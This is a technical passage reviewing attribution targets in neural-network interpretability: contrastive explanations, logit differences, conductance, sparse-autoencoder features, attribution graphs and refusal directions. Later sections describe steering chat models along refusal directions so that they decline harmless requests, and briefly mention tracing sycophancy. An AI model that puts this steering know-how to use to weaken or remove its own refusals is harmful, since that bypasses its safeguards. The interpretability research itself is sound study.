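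A language model has tens of thousands of possible outputs, and each choice determines grammar, meaning and topic at once. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, illustrate this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". With the score of "barking" as the target, gradient times input gives the most credit to the last word, "from". That word matters because the next verb must end in "-ing", but it would matter just as much for "crying" or "walking". The most credit goes to "dog" when the foil is "crying" and to "stop" when the foil is "walking", presumably because people more often want to stop something unpleasant.

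Yin and Neubig adapted three attribution methods by replacing the score of the actual token with the difference between its score and the foil's. For gradient times input, the share of a token with embedding $x_i$ becomes

$$A_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t) - q(y_f)\big)$$

where $q$ is the model's score, $y_t$ the actual token and $y_f$ the foil. Another method erases a token and measures how far the gap between the two scores shrinks. The third takes the size of the gradient, without a sign, so it shows which tokens affect the choice but not which way they push it.

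They tested the results on BLiMP, a dataset of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the word "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good explanation of "themselves" against "herself" should rank "teenagers" highly. On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters, the contrastive versions generally found such words better than the ordinary versions, which did not always beat random scores. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the decisive word and the prediction. That makes sense if ordinary attributions give too much credit to the words just before the prediction, as in the "barking" example.

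The user study tested whether explanations help people to predict the model. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text, two possible next words and, in most cases, an explanation of GPT-2's choice. They had to guess which word GPT-2 had preferred. Yin and Neubig chose easily confused word pairs and balanced the examples so that the model was right half the time. Together the students made 4,000 guesses:

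| Explanation | All guesses correct | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The foil raised users' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with either method. Yin and Neubig report this small difference as significant, but even with the best explanation, users predicted GPT-2's mistakes only slightly better than chance. For erasure, the foil also raised the share of explanations that users found useful by 18 points.

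*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALTI-Logit, which splits the logit difference without using gradients. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, computes its final activation as a running sum to which each layer adds a vector. Projecting these vectors onto the output direction for a word shows how much each one adds to that word's logit. The vectors added by attention can be split further by the position they came from.

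By the later layers, however, the activation at each position contains information from several words, so the method estimates how much comes from each word and divides the position's contribution in proportion. In the paper's illustration, two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to the next word. The word "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, so it receives 5 + 1 = 6 logits. The method repeats the calculation for the foil and subtracts the result from the first to get the contrastive shares.

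Ferrando and colleagues' main example is "A report about the Impressionists", which GPT-2 Small should continue with "has" rather than "have". The decisive word is "report", and the plural "Impressionists" is a distraction. ALTI-Logit correctly attributes the choice of "has" to "report". The contrastive versions of erasure, gradient size and gradient times input all fail to do this, and they disagree with one another. On BLiMP and two other datasets, ALTI-Logit and a simpler version of it matched the grammatical evidence better than those methods did. Ferrando and colleagues also found that GPT-2 XL was considerably more likely to give the wrong form a higher logit when the decisive words contributed little to the logit difference.

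These grammar tests assume that a model that gets the grammar right uses the word a grammarian would point to. In "Many people have", however, both "many" and "people" show that the subject is plural. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two BLiMP subsets because so many of the sentences in them had this form. A contrast can also compare two words that the model is unlikely to produce. In the Impressionists example, "has" had a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, so nearly 98% of the probability was on other words.

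### "Mary" or "John"

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the natural foil is "John", the subject.

The model's performance looks very different depending on the measure. Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found that the average logit difference was 3.56 and that the model preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. But the right name had an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later audit of the same model, puts its accuracy at 79.7%. These figures are compatible if some third word, such as "the", often has a substantial probability and is sometimes more likely than either name.

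Wang and colleagues traced the behavior to 26 attention heads by working backward from the logit difference, replacing one head's signal at a time with that head's signal from a sentence about three unrelated people. Some of the 26 heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this information to direct the last group, the name movers, away from "John", so the name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

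Wang and colleagues also found two heads that reduce the model's preference for the right answer. These negative name movers attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logits of those names. The researchers speculate that the heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its training loss on sentences where the obvious name is wrong.

Zhang and Nanda's patching experiment missed one of the two negative name movers when it used the probability of "Mary" as its target. In their corrupted prompt, Mary gives a book, so the expected answer becomes "John" and the average probability of "Mary" is 0.03. Patching a head that suppresses "Mary" can therefore lower this probability by at most 0.03. They counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which here required a drop of at least 0.027. Patching the missed head produced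 a drop of 0.022. In a second test, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, and the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005. They then found neither negative name mover using the probability, but still found both using the logit difference.

The metric can also change where a model seems to store its knowledge. Earlier research had suggested that language models retrieve a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, while they process the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 XL by patching MLP layers, which process each token separately. They compared the total effect at the last subject token with the total effect at the middle ones:

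| How the prompt was corrupted | Ratio for probability | Ratio for logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise on the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token appears to matter most when we use the probability, but its advantage nearly disappears in one setting and reverses in the other when we use the logit difference.

Counting how often a patch changes the answer is an even coarser measure. If a patch reduces the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 3.5 to 0.5, it removes 86% of the difference, but "Mary" still has the higher logit, so the count doesn't change. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* therefore prefers the fractional change in the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for finding the components involved, but consider accuracy a good choice for confirming a finding, since researchers often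 want to know whether the model gets the answer right.

### Components that work by suppressing a rival

A component can make an answer more probable without raising that answer's logit. Suppose the toy classifier has a third hidden unit whose only effect is to subtract 2 from the cougar logit. The lynx logit stays at 4 and the cougar logit falls from 3 to 1, so the lynx probability rises from 73% to 95%. An attribution of the lynx logit assigns the new unit 0, while an attribution of the logit difference assigns it 2.

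*Layer-wise Target Propagation* acknowledges this weakness in its own method, which traces the logit of one token back through the network. In one experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, it ranked the components by their attributions for the indirect-object task and restored them in that order. After a tiny fraction of the components had been restored, the probability of the right name passed 140% of its normal value. It then fell as components that oppose the answer were restored. The paper attributes this fall partly to approximation errors and partly to the choice of target, since a drop in a rival's logit raises the answer's probability without changing the answer's logit.

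The paper gives the negative name movers as an example of what its method misses. They are not the clearest example, because they mainly lower the logit of "Mary" itself, and an attribution of that logit can register this as a negative share. The method completely misses only components that act solely on other tokens. To include suppression, the paper suggests changing the target to a "logit residual", which would avoid the final softmax.

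### What a contrast cancels

Zhang and Nanda defend the logit difference with the example of an attention head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head does not help the model choose between "Mary" and "John", so they want to leave it out of an explanation of that choice. Subtracting one logit from the other cancels the head's effect, but the model may still need the head to predict a name rather than some other word.

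Suppose the logits are 10 for "Mary", 6.5 for "John" and 9 for "the", and these are the only candidates. "Mary" has a probability of 72%. Removing a head that adds 3 to the logit of each name lowers those logits to 7 and 3.5. The difference between them is still 3.5, so patching with the logit difference as the target shows no effect. But the probability of "Mary" falls to 12%, and "the" becomes the most likely output.

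An attribution of the logit difference explains why the model favored one output over another, assuming it produces one of them. This matters when both outputs share the property being investigated. For example, contrasting two harmful answers to a question can show why the model favored one of them, but whatever led it to give a harmful answer at all may cancel out in the subtraction.

One check is to repeat the analysis with a foil from outside the shared category. In the example, comparing "Mary" with "the" credits the head with its full 3 logits. Another is to use a target that covers all outputs, such as the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole distribution of next-token probabilities has moved from the clean run. Zhang and Nanda consider it a reasonable choice for finding circuits, and with their original corrupted prompts it also detected both negative name movers. It would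 detect the removal of the name-raising head too, but it would not show whether the head helps the model choose a name over other words or choose which name.

### Choosing a foil from a large vocabulary

Sometimes the task provides the foil. In a BLiMP pair it is the ungrammatical word, and in the indirect-object task it is the other name in the prompt. In a patching experiment it is the answer to the corrupted prompt, such as "Rome" when that prompt asks about the Colosseum. The same approach applies to paired completions and the preference pairs used to train reward models.

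Otherwise, one can choose an output that the model might plausibly have produced. Walter and colleagues suggest choosing competing classes from among the most probable and adding the least probable one, or just comparing the most probable class with the least probable. *CASE* (2025) identifies the classes that an image classifier frequently confuses with the target and removes the part of the gradient that they share. Yin and Neubig used a similar criterion for half of the word pairs in their user study. They measured how much probability GPT-2 gives to word b where the text has word a, did the same in reverse, and took the smaller number, which is high only if the model confuses the words in both directions.

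The runner-up is not always an informative foil in a language model, because the vocabulary contains several versions of many words. If the foil for "black" is "Black", the explanation will be about capitalization. A very improbable foil differs from the output in too many ways. Almost any grammatical cue would distinguish "barking" from a random noun, so the explanation may again credit "from".

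Yin and Neubig also tried to avoid choosing a single foil by using many and grouping the results. They took the ten most frequent words in each major part of speech as targets and the 10,000 most frequent vocabulary items as foils, and computed contrastive explanations for each target on 500 sentences. They then clustered foils whose explanations highlighted similar parts of the text.

Many of the groups reflect a recognizable distinction. For the target "he", one group consists of "she", "her", "hers" and "herself", whereas the words closest to "she" in GPT-2's embeddings include pronouns of both genders. For "man", one group consists mostly of words for inanimate things, such as "fruit", "ship" and "glass". For "black", one group consists of other colors and another of words such as "Asian", "Chinese" and "English". In a sentence about general relativity that continues with "black holes",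 the word "relativity" helps distinguish "black" from other colors.

Groups like these let a researcher pick one foil for each kind of decision instead of examining thousands. Some groups are less clearly defined, though. For the target "five", one group consists mainly of very common words such as "the", "to" and "and". Contrasting "five" with these words shows why GPT-2 predicted a number, but not why it predicted "five" in particular.

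## Hidden units and learned features as targets

The targets so far have all come from a model's last layer, but an attribution method can just as easily explain a number from the middle of the network. In the toy classifier, that could be the activation of h2, the hidden unit that adds up ear tufts and snow. We can also treat h2 as a candidate cause, or as a waypoint, in which case we measure how much of an input's effect on the output passes through it.

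### Target, candidate cause and waypoint

When h2 is the target, it replaces F in the integrated gradients formula, which gives the familiar shares of 1 for tufts and 1 for snow.

With h2 as a candidate cause, F is an output again, such as the lynx logit. The share of h2 is the gradient of F with respect to h2, added up over the change in h2 along the path:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_2}\,\frac{dh_2}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

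For the lynx logit, this is again 2.

For the waypoint, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define *conductance*. They expand the integrated gradients formula with the chain rule and keep only the route through one unit:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_i^{h_2} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_2}\,\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The conductances for the lynx logit are:

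| Input | Through h1 | Through h2 | Input's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tufts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Snow | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit's share | 2 | 2 | 4 |

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) shows that summing one input's flow through all the units gives that input's integrated gradient, and summing the flow from all inputs through one unit gives that unit's total conductance. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) proves that total conductance equals integrated gradients applied directly to the hidden layer, along the path its activations follow. A unit's share as a candidate cause is therefore its total conductance.

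The numbers in the h2 column match the attribution of h2 itself only because h2 has a weight of 1 in the lynx logit. The "snowy pines" logit is 1.5·h2, so the h2 column for that logit is 1.5 for tufts and 1.5 for snow. Both numbers are 0 for the cougar logit and −0.5 for the lynx logit minus the snowy pines logit. The attribution of h2 stays at 1 and 1 whichever logit is explained. A developer who had taken h2 for a tuft detector can learn from it that the unit responds just as strongly to snow, but not that h2 supports two classes or that it raises the snowy pines logit more than the lynx logit.

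### Which number is the unit?

A request to explain a hidden unit is ambiguous because one unit usually produces many values per input. An image classifier applies the same filter at every position in the image, and a language model computes each hidden unit once per token. In the example in Captum's *Neuron Attribution*, a layer has 12 channels of 32 by 32 positions, so the user has to give a channel, a row and a column to select one neuron.

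The software also accepts a range of neurons, with a warning that the result explains the sum of their activations, not each neuron separately. In the toy classifier, selecting both hidden units returns 2 for fur, 1 for tufts and 1 for snow. These are the inputs' shares of h1 + h2, so they don't show what either unit responds to.

Captum's implementation of conductance does not accept a sum of hidden units, because it needs the gradient of the output with respect to the selected value. If the output is the lynx logit minus the snowy pines logit, adding 1 to h1 raises the output by 1, while adding 1 to h2 lowers it by 0.5. Either change adds 1 to the sum of h1 and h2, so the effect of adding 1 to the sum is undefined. Dhamdhere and colleagues calculate the conductance of a whole filter by adding up the conductances of its neurons.

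Another choice is whether to explain the activation before or after the nonlinearity. Suppose h2 were ReLU(tufts + snow − 3). For the photograph, the value before ReLU is −1, so the activation is 0. The activation is also 0 at the baseline, so every share of it is 0. But the value before ReLU has risen from −3 to −1, and this increase of 2 divides into 1 for tufts and 1 for snow. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing features in image generators, explains the value before the nonlinearity because it is an exact sum of contributions from earlier features and remains informative when the feature is off. The disadvantage is that some of the credit goes to changes that never reach the rest of the network.

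One can reduce a filter's activations on an image to a single number by adding them up over all positions or by taking the largest. If one photograph activates the filter at a strength of 5 in one place and another activates it at a strength of 1 in ten places, the sum ranks the second photograph higher and the maximum ranks the first higher. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) discusses this choice for finding images that illustrate a filter. The sum favors images that show the pattern in several places, while the maximum favors one strong occurrence, which can be hard to interpret when it takes up only a small part of the picture.

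### What activates a unit and what it causes

Researchers often judge a hidden unit by how strongly it fires, but a unit can fire strongly without affecting the output. Apart from conductance, a common measure of its effect is *internal influence*, which Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, define as an average gradient:

$$\chi_j = \int \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{z = h(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

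Here h is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, $z_j$ is unit j in that layer, and g is the rest of the network, ending in the target. P is a distribution over inputs, which may be a single photograph, all photographs of a class, or the points on the line from a baseline to an input.

Unlike conductance, internal influence does not multiply by the change in the unit's activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that this can give the wrong sign. If a unit's activation falls from 0 to −1 and the output equals that activation, the output falls by 1, yet the influence is +1. The +1 is correct as a rate of change, since a higher activation would raise the output. Conductance instead measures how much of the change in output came through the unit.

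Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four measures on a classifier of the Inception type, with the logit of the predicted class as the target. For 100 images, they took the ten filters that each measure ranked highest, removed them one at a time, and correlated the measure with the drop in the logit. In a second test, they trained small classifiers on a few highly ranked filters, with five classes to tell apart:

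| Measure | Correlation with the drop | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Among the ten most active filters, activation strength barely predicts the effect of removing a filter. Gradient times activation predicts it best. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this an artifact, since removing one filter at a time is close to measuring a gradient, but it is still the best predictor for someone who plans to remove only one filter. Conductance did well when they removed several. Removing an average of 3.7 filters with the highest conductance changed the prediction, whereas removing the ten with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 images.

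Leino and colleagues found a similar gap between activation and effect in a layer of 4,096 units in the classifier VGG16. They selected units by their influence on a class's score or by their activation, set the others to zero, and checked how many images of the class the network still recognized. The full network recognized 14% of the chainsaws, compared with 71% for the best selection by influence and 21% for the best selection by activation. They could match the full network with as few as 1% of the units if they chose by influence, but needed at least half if they chose by activation.

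Once an influential unit has been found, it can be made the target to see what it responds to. In one experiment, the original target was the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible", and the most influential unit in most photographs responded to the car's roof.

### Conditional attribution

Explaining a unit shows everything that activates it, including things that make no difference to the class in question. *Conditional attribution* starts from the class and follows only the credit that passes through chosen units. Achtibat and colleagues built their version, Concept Relevance Propagation, on an older method that passes credit, or relevance, backward layer by layer. If unit j has relevance $R_j$, and input i contributed $z_{ij}$ to its total of $z_j$, then i receives

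$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

The conditional version sets $R_j$ to zero for every unit in the layer that is not on the user's list, then continues backward. In the toy classifier, the lynx logit of 4 gives h1 and h2 2 points each. If only h2 is on the list, h1's points are dropped and h2's points go to tufts and snow. This result matches the conductance, but the two methods can differ in deeper networks because conductance averages over a path, while the conditional version makes one backward pass for the actual input.

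In another version of VGG16, Achtibat and colleagues found four filters that all activate on buttons. For a photograph of a remote control, two that respond to round buttons had positive relevance for the correct class, one that responds to keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. Someone who looked only at the activations might have merged the four into a single button detector, even though the network uses them to tell the two classes apart.

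Another filter responds to thin white strokes. Achtibat and colleagues found it using a photograph of a watermarked safe, then searched for other classes where it was relevant. It responded to watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops, screws and can openers, among others. But it also responded to the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spiderwebs, which are legitimate evidence for those classes. Removing the filter to stop the network from relying on watermarks could therefore make it worse at recognizing pumas.

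They also tested whether people can spot a shortcut from such explanations. They trained one classifier to rely on a thick black border around the image and another to ignore it. For each explanation method, 25 participants judged whether the border affected the prediction. With conditional maps and example images, participants were right 89% of the time when the border mattered and 73% when it didn't. With Grad-CAM the figures were 75% and 53%, and with integrated gradients they were 54% and 50%, about the same as guessing. Participants with integrated gradients were the most confident. The example images may account for much of the improvement, since the other groups saw only heat maps.

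The user of a conditional map still has to choose the units. Relevance rankings can guide the choice, but a unit can rank highly by chance. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) replaces the ranking with a statistical test, which checks whether a group of units helps predict the real outcome once the rest of the layer is known. Testing starts with the whole layer and moves on to smaller groups only when the larger group passes, which limits the chance of selecting even one wrong group. The paper applies the test to a network that predicts how accessible a stretch of zebrafish DNA is in 12 cell types. The test selected 112 of 352 units, and the conditional maps of many of them matched known binding sites for regulatory proteins.

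The test can use either activations or relevance scores. In a simulation with 32 units, 8 were informative about the outcome and used by the network, 8 were informative but unused, 8 were shortcuts that the network used although they were uninformative, and 8 were neither informative nor used. With enough data, the test on activations found all 16 informative units, while the test on relevance scores found only the 8 that the network also used. The test left out the shortcuts, as intended, but an auditor who wants to know what a model wrongly relies on would be looking for those units, and a relevance ranking would have included some of them.

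### Active features and causal features in language models

Features learned by a sparse autoencoder show the same gap between activation and effect. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders on the middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and estimated the effect of each feature on a logit difference. If feature j has strength $f_j$ and direction $d_j$, and h is the layer's activation, its attribution is

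$$A_j = f_j\; d_j\cdot\nabla_h\,(z_c - z_f)$$

One prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The correct answer is "Sacramento", and Templeton and colleagues used "Albany" as the foil. They also set each active feature to zero and measured the change. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Together they look like a chain of reasoning from the player to the city. This chain was not apparent from the activations, where the Lakers feature ranked 70th, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions.

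When the prompt asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. So the attribution depends on the question, not just on the mention of Bryant. The paper calls the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and the result also depends on the foil. With some other foils, the highest-ranked features related to trivia questions or geography in general. Templeton and colleagues suspect these features lead the model to continue with a city name rather than some other phrase. With "Albany" as the foil, that contribution would cancel, since Albany is also a city.

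### Attribution graphs

In an *attribution graph*, every feature is both a target and a candidate cause. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic builds such graphs:

1. Train a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what the model's MLP layers will output. In their version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to all later ones.
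2. For one prompt, replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features and add back whatever it got wrong, so that the output matches the original exactly.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values for that prompt, which makes the direct effects between features linear.
4. Draw an edge from each active feature s to each later feature t.

The weight of an edge is the activation of s times the weight that connects it to t, and the incoming edges add up to the value of t before its nonlinearity:

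$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t} \qquad\qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

In one example, a model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The embedding of "Digital" acts on features for that word, so those features are targets. They are also causes, because they act on features that promote a D in the right position. The D features feed into features that promote "DAG" as a whole.

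A complete graph can have millions of edges, so the method has to discard most of them, and the choice of output affects which ones it keeps. The method ignores the signs of the edge weights and scales the weights entering each node so that they add up to 1. It multiplies the scaled weights along every path from a feature to an output token, adds up the products, and weights each token by its probability. It then keeps the features that together account for about 80% of the total influence. In one graph, this left 55 nodes, whereas a threshold of 95% left 236.

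In the toy classifier with its original two classes, the same rule gives h1 and h2 half of the influence each on the lynx logit, and gives h1 all of the influence on the cougar logit. If both logits are outputs, weighted by their probabilities of 73% and 27%, h1 has 63% of the influence and h2 has 37%. If the lynx logit is the only output, each has 50%. If the cougar logit is the only output, h2 has none, and the method discards it along with the tufts and snow, although its activation is 2 in all three cases. The method therefore maps only the part of the model's computation that led to the chosen outputs.

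### Other targets for attribution graphs

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) calls the dependence on output tokens a "token bottleneck". If a model responds to a toxic prompt with something harmless, a graph that ends in the response can explain the harmless words, but it does not directly explain how the model recognized the toxicity. The paper instead uses the score of a toxicity probe, trained on the model's activations, as the target. A graph that ends in this score has the same limitation as an attribution of h2. It can show what made the toxicity detectable, but not whether the model used that information in its response.

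Users can now choose such targets in standard software. The library introduced in *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) selects output tokens by default, taking up to ten to cover 95% of the probability. The *circuit-tracer* package on PyPI, uploaded from a modified copy of the library, includes a demonstration that uses specific logits or directions as targets. *DifFRACT* starts its graphs from a single feature, such as one for cat eyes, and works backward. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) adds custom targets to graphs of a Qwen model to trace refusal and sycophancy.

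Tools that describe activations in words still require a choice of target. A description such as "ear tufts or snow" is not a number, so an attribution method cannot divide it, and it does not specify how the unit affects the output. *ADAG* (2026) automatically describes the parts of an attribution graph, and its target also determines which neurons are described. The method adds up the logits of the most probable next tokens, computes each neuron's contribution to that sum, and keeps the neurons above a threshold. It then groups these neurons and has the groups described in words. If "Mary" and "John" are both among the most probable tokens, a neuron that adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" and subtracts 1 from that of "John" contributes nothing to the sum. The method would drop this neuron before the description stage, although it may determine which name the model writes.

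### What features leave unexplained

Learned features should be better targets than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, but they can be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active for all twelve, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders produced more specific features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group related features by hand. This brings back the problem with sums, because an explanation of the group no longer shows which member responded to what.

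Sometimes the important feature is inactive. Haiku has features that promote answers such as "I can't answer that", and recognizing a famous name suppresses them. Explaining why the model invents facts about a person requires explaining why these features stayed off, but a standard graph shows only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the unknown "Michael Batkin". Once researchers have found such a feature, they can use its value before the nonlinearity as a target.

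Features also miss part of the activation. The autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues left up to 35% of the variance in Sonnet's middle layer unexplained. In an attribution graph, the uncaptured part of an activation appears as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no incoming edges, so the explanation stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the features behind the refusal came from.

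The method also cannot explain how the model chooses where to attend, because it holds attention patterns fixed. When asked in a multiple-choice question when World War II ended, Haiku answers "B", for 1945. The graph attributes this answer to a feature that fires on tokens after "(B)", but does not explain why the model attended there, even though the choice of 1945 depends on that attention. In further experiments, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that fire on the correct option and strongly affect the answer, but they had to search for them by hand.

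## Directions that stand for a behavior

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers have to work out afterward what each one represents. They can also start with a behavior, such as refusing a request, and look for a direction in the activations that goes with it. The projection of the activations onto that direction is then the target of the explanation.

### From examples to a target

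The simplest way to get such a direction is to subtract one average from another. Run the model on examples with the behavior and on examples without it, record the activation at a chosen layer and token, and take the difference in means:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}} \qquad\qquad F(x) = v\cdot h(x)$$

The length of v scales every share by the same factor, so only its direction matters for a ranking.

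The alternative is to train a linear probe, often by logistic regression, and use its weights as v. Suppose a hidden unit is slightly more active on average in one group of examples but varies widely within both. The difference in means includes this gap in full, while a probe usually gives the unit less weight because the unit predicts the label poorly. A reward head is also a direction of this kind, but it is learned from human preferences.

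### Tracing a refusal back to the prompt

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that many open chat models have a refusal direction: adding it to the activations makes the model decline even harmless requests. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) asked which concepts in a prompt activate this direction in Gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google. They proceeded as follows:

1. Average the layer-15 activations at the last prompt token over harmful instructions, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract to get the refusal direction r.
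2. For a new prompt, take the projection R = r·h at the same layer and token as the target.
3. Compute the gradient of R with respect to the layer-5 activation at every prompt token.
4. Multiply that gradient with the direction $d_i$ of each SAE feature at layer 5, and add up the results over the tokens.
5. Add the highest-scoring features to the prompt's layer-5 activations, one at a time, and see how the model responds.

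The score in step 4 is

$$\mathrm{RG}_i = \sum_t d_i\cdot\nabla_{x_t} R$$

where $x_t$ is the layer-5 activation at token t. Unlike the attribution that Templeton and colleagues used, it leaves out the feature's strength on the prompt. A feature can therefore score highly while inactive. The score shows which concepts would push the model toward refusing, not which ones contributed to R. That suits the three prompts in the study, because the model answered all of them without refusing:

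| Request | Features tested by steering |
|---|---|
| Develop a strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination |
| Run a wet-lab experiment on the effect of a new bacteria | Death, infectious disease, apocalypse |
| Get a client to transfer money for a service | Scam, hiding, fake |

Steering with these features led the model to refuse, in wording that matched the feature. After the researchers added "infectious disease", for example, the model objected that the experiment could create a "potentially dangerous pathogen". For the hugging prompt, they also tried randomly chosen features, which had a smaller effect on R. The features with the most negative scores on that prompt included ones for social gestures and farewells, which are harmless interpretations of a hug.

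The model answered without the added feature and refused with it, which is stronger evidence that the feature triggered the refusal than the refusal's wording. The refusal may be determined before the model writes its justification, and the feature is still present in the prompt's activations while the model writes it.

The researchers wrote the prompts by hand to be close to the border between answering and refusing, and described them as "very cherry-picked". Even with these prompts, the results seemed sensitive to phrasing. Prompts farther from the border produced less interpretable features. This is to be expected, because a gradient measures the effect of small changes and may be a poor guide when only a large change would alter the model's decision.

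Researchers can also use the direction to study which parts of the network matter for refusal. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, presented at ICML in 2026, found that steering only 28–48% of the upstream components in four open-weight models keeps 88–101% of the full steering effect.

### The first word of a refusal

A simpler target would be the logit of a refusal's first word. Refusals often begin with "I", as in "I cannot help with that", while a helpful answer might begin with "Here". Computing the difference between these two logits doesn't require collecting examples. But a model asked for a cover letter may also begin with "I", and a refusal can begin with "Unfortunately". Attributing the logit of "I" would credit anything that favors writing in the first person.

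Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ways of finding the features that control refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Attribution patching with only the first word as its target often selected irrelevant features and did poorly. Choosing the features closest to the refusal direction worked for Llama but not for Gemma. They got the best results by shortlisting the ten features closest to the refusal direction at each layer, then ranking the shortlist by effect on the first word. The comparison somewhat favors the direction, because they treated steering with it as the upper bound for a set of features to approach.

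They then repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request. Some features appeared in every category, and these had the most direct effect on refusal. Others appeared only in certain categories and seemed to represent particular harms, such as violence or drugs. Intervening on the harm features changed the refusal features' activity by about half in both models, compared with 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama for random features. This fits the refusal-gradient study, in which concepts such as "scam" and "infectious disease" also acted on refusal from an earlier layer.

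Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested whether refusals reflect moral judgments in OLMo-3, an open model, by patching increasingly large parts of its representation of moral content from one request into a matching one. As the patch grew, the model's moral judgments followed it more closely, but its effect on refusals stopped growing once it included a single direction for harm. About three-quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral content. A high projection onto OLMo-3's refusal direction is therefore better evidence that the model registered harm than that it judged the request wrong. However, the causal test used only 42 pairs of requests, and refusals in Llama-3.1-8B appeared to draw on moral content more broadly.

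There are also several refusal directions to choose from. Models decline requests that are dangerous, lack information, or ask for something the model cannot do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built eleven directions from such categories in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. The typical cosine between two of them was 0.4–0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Even these values may overstate how similar the directions are, because activations at the end of a prompt vary in few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson calculates that cosines of up to 0.41 in OLMo-3 and 0.51 in Llama can arise there by chance.

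Despite these differences, adding any of the eleven directions made the model refuse more often, on both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details. Steering therefore cannot determine which direction to use as a target. Similarly, in the toy classifier, adding 1 to either h1 or h2 raises the lynx logit by 1, but h1's attribution goes entirely to fur, while h2's goes to tufts and snow.

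### Persona vectors

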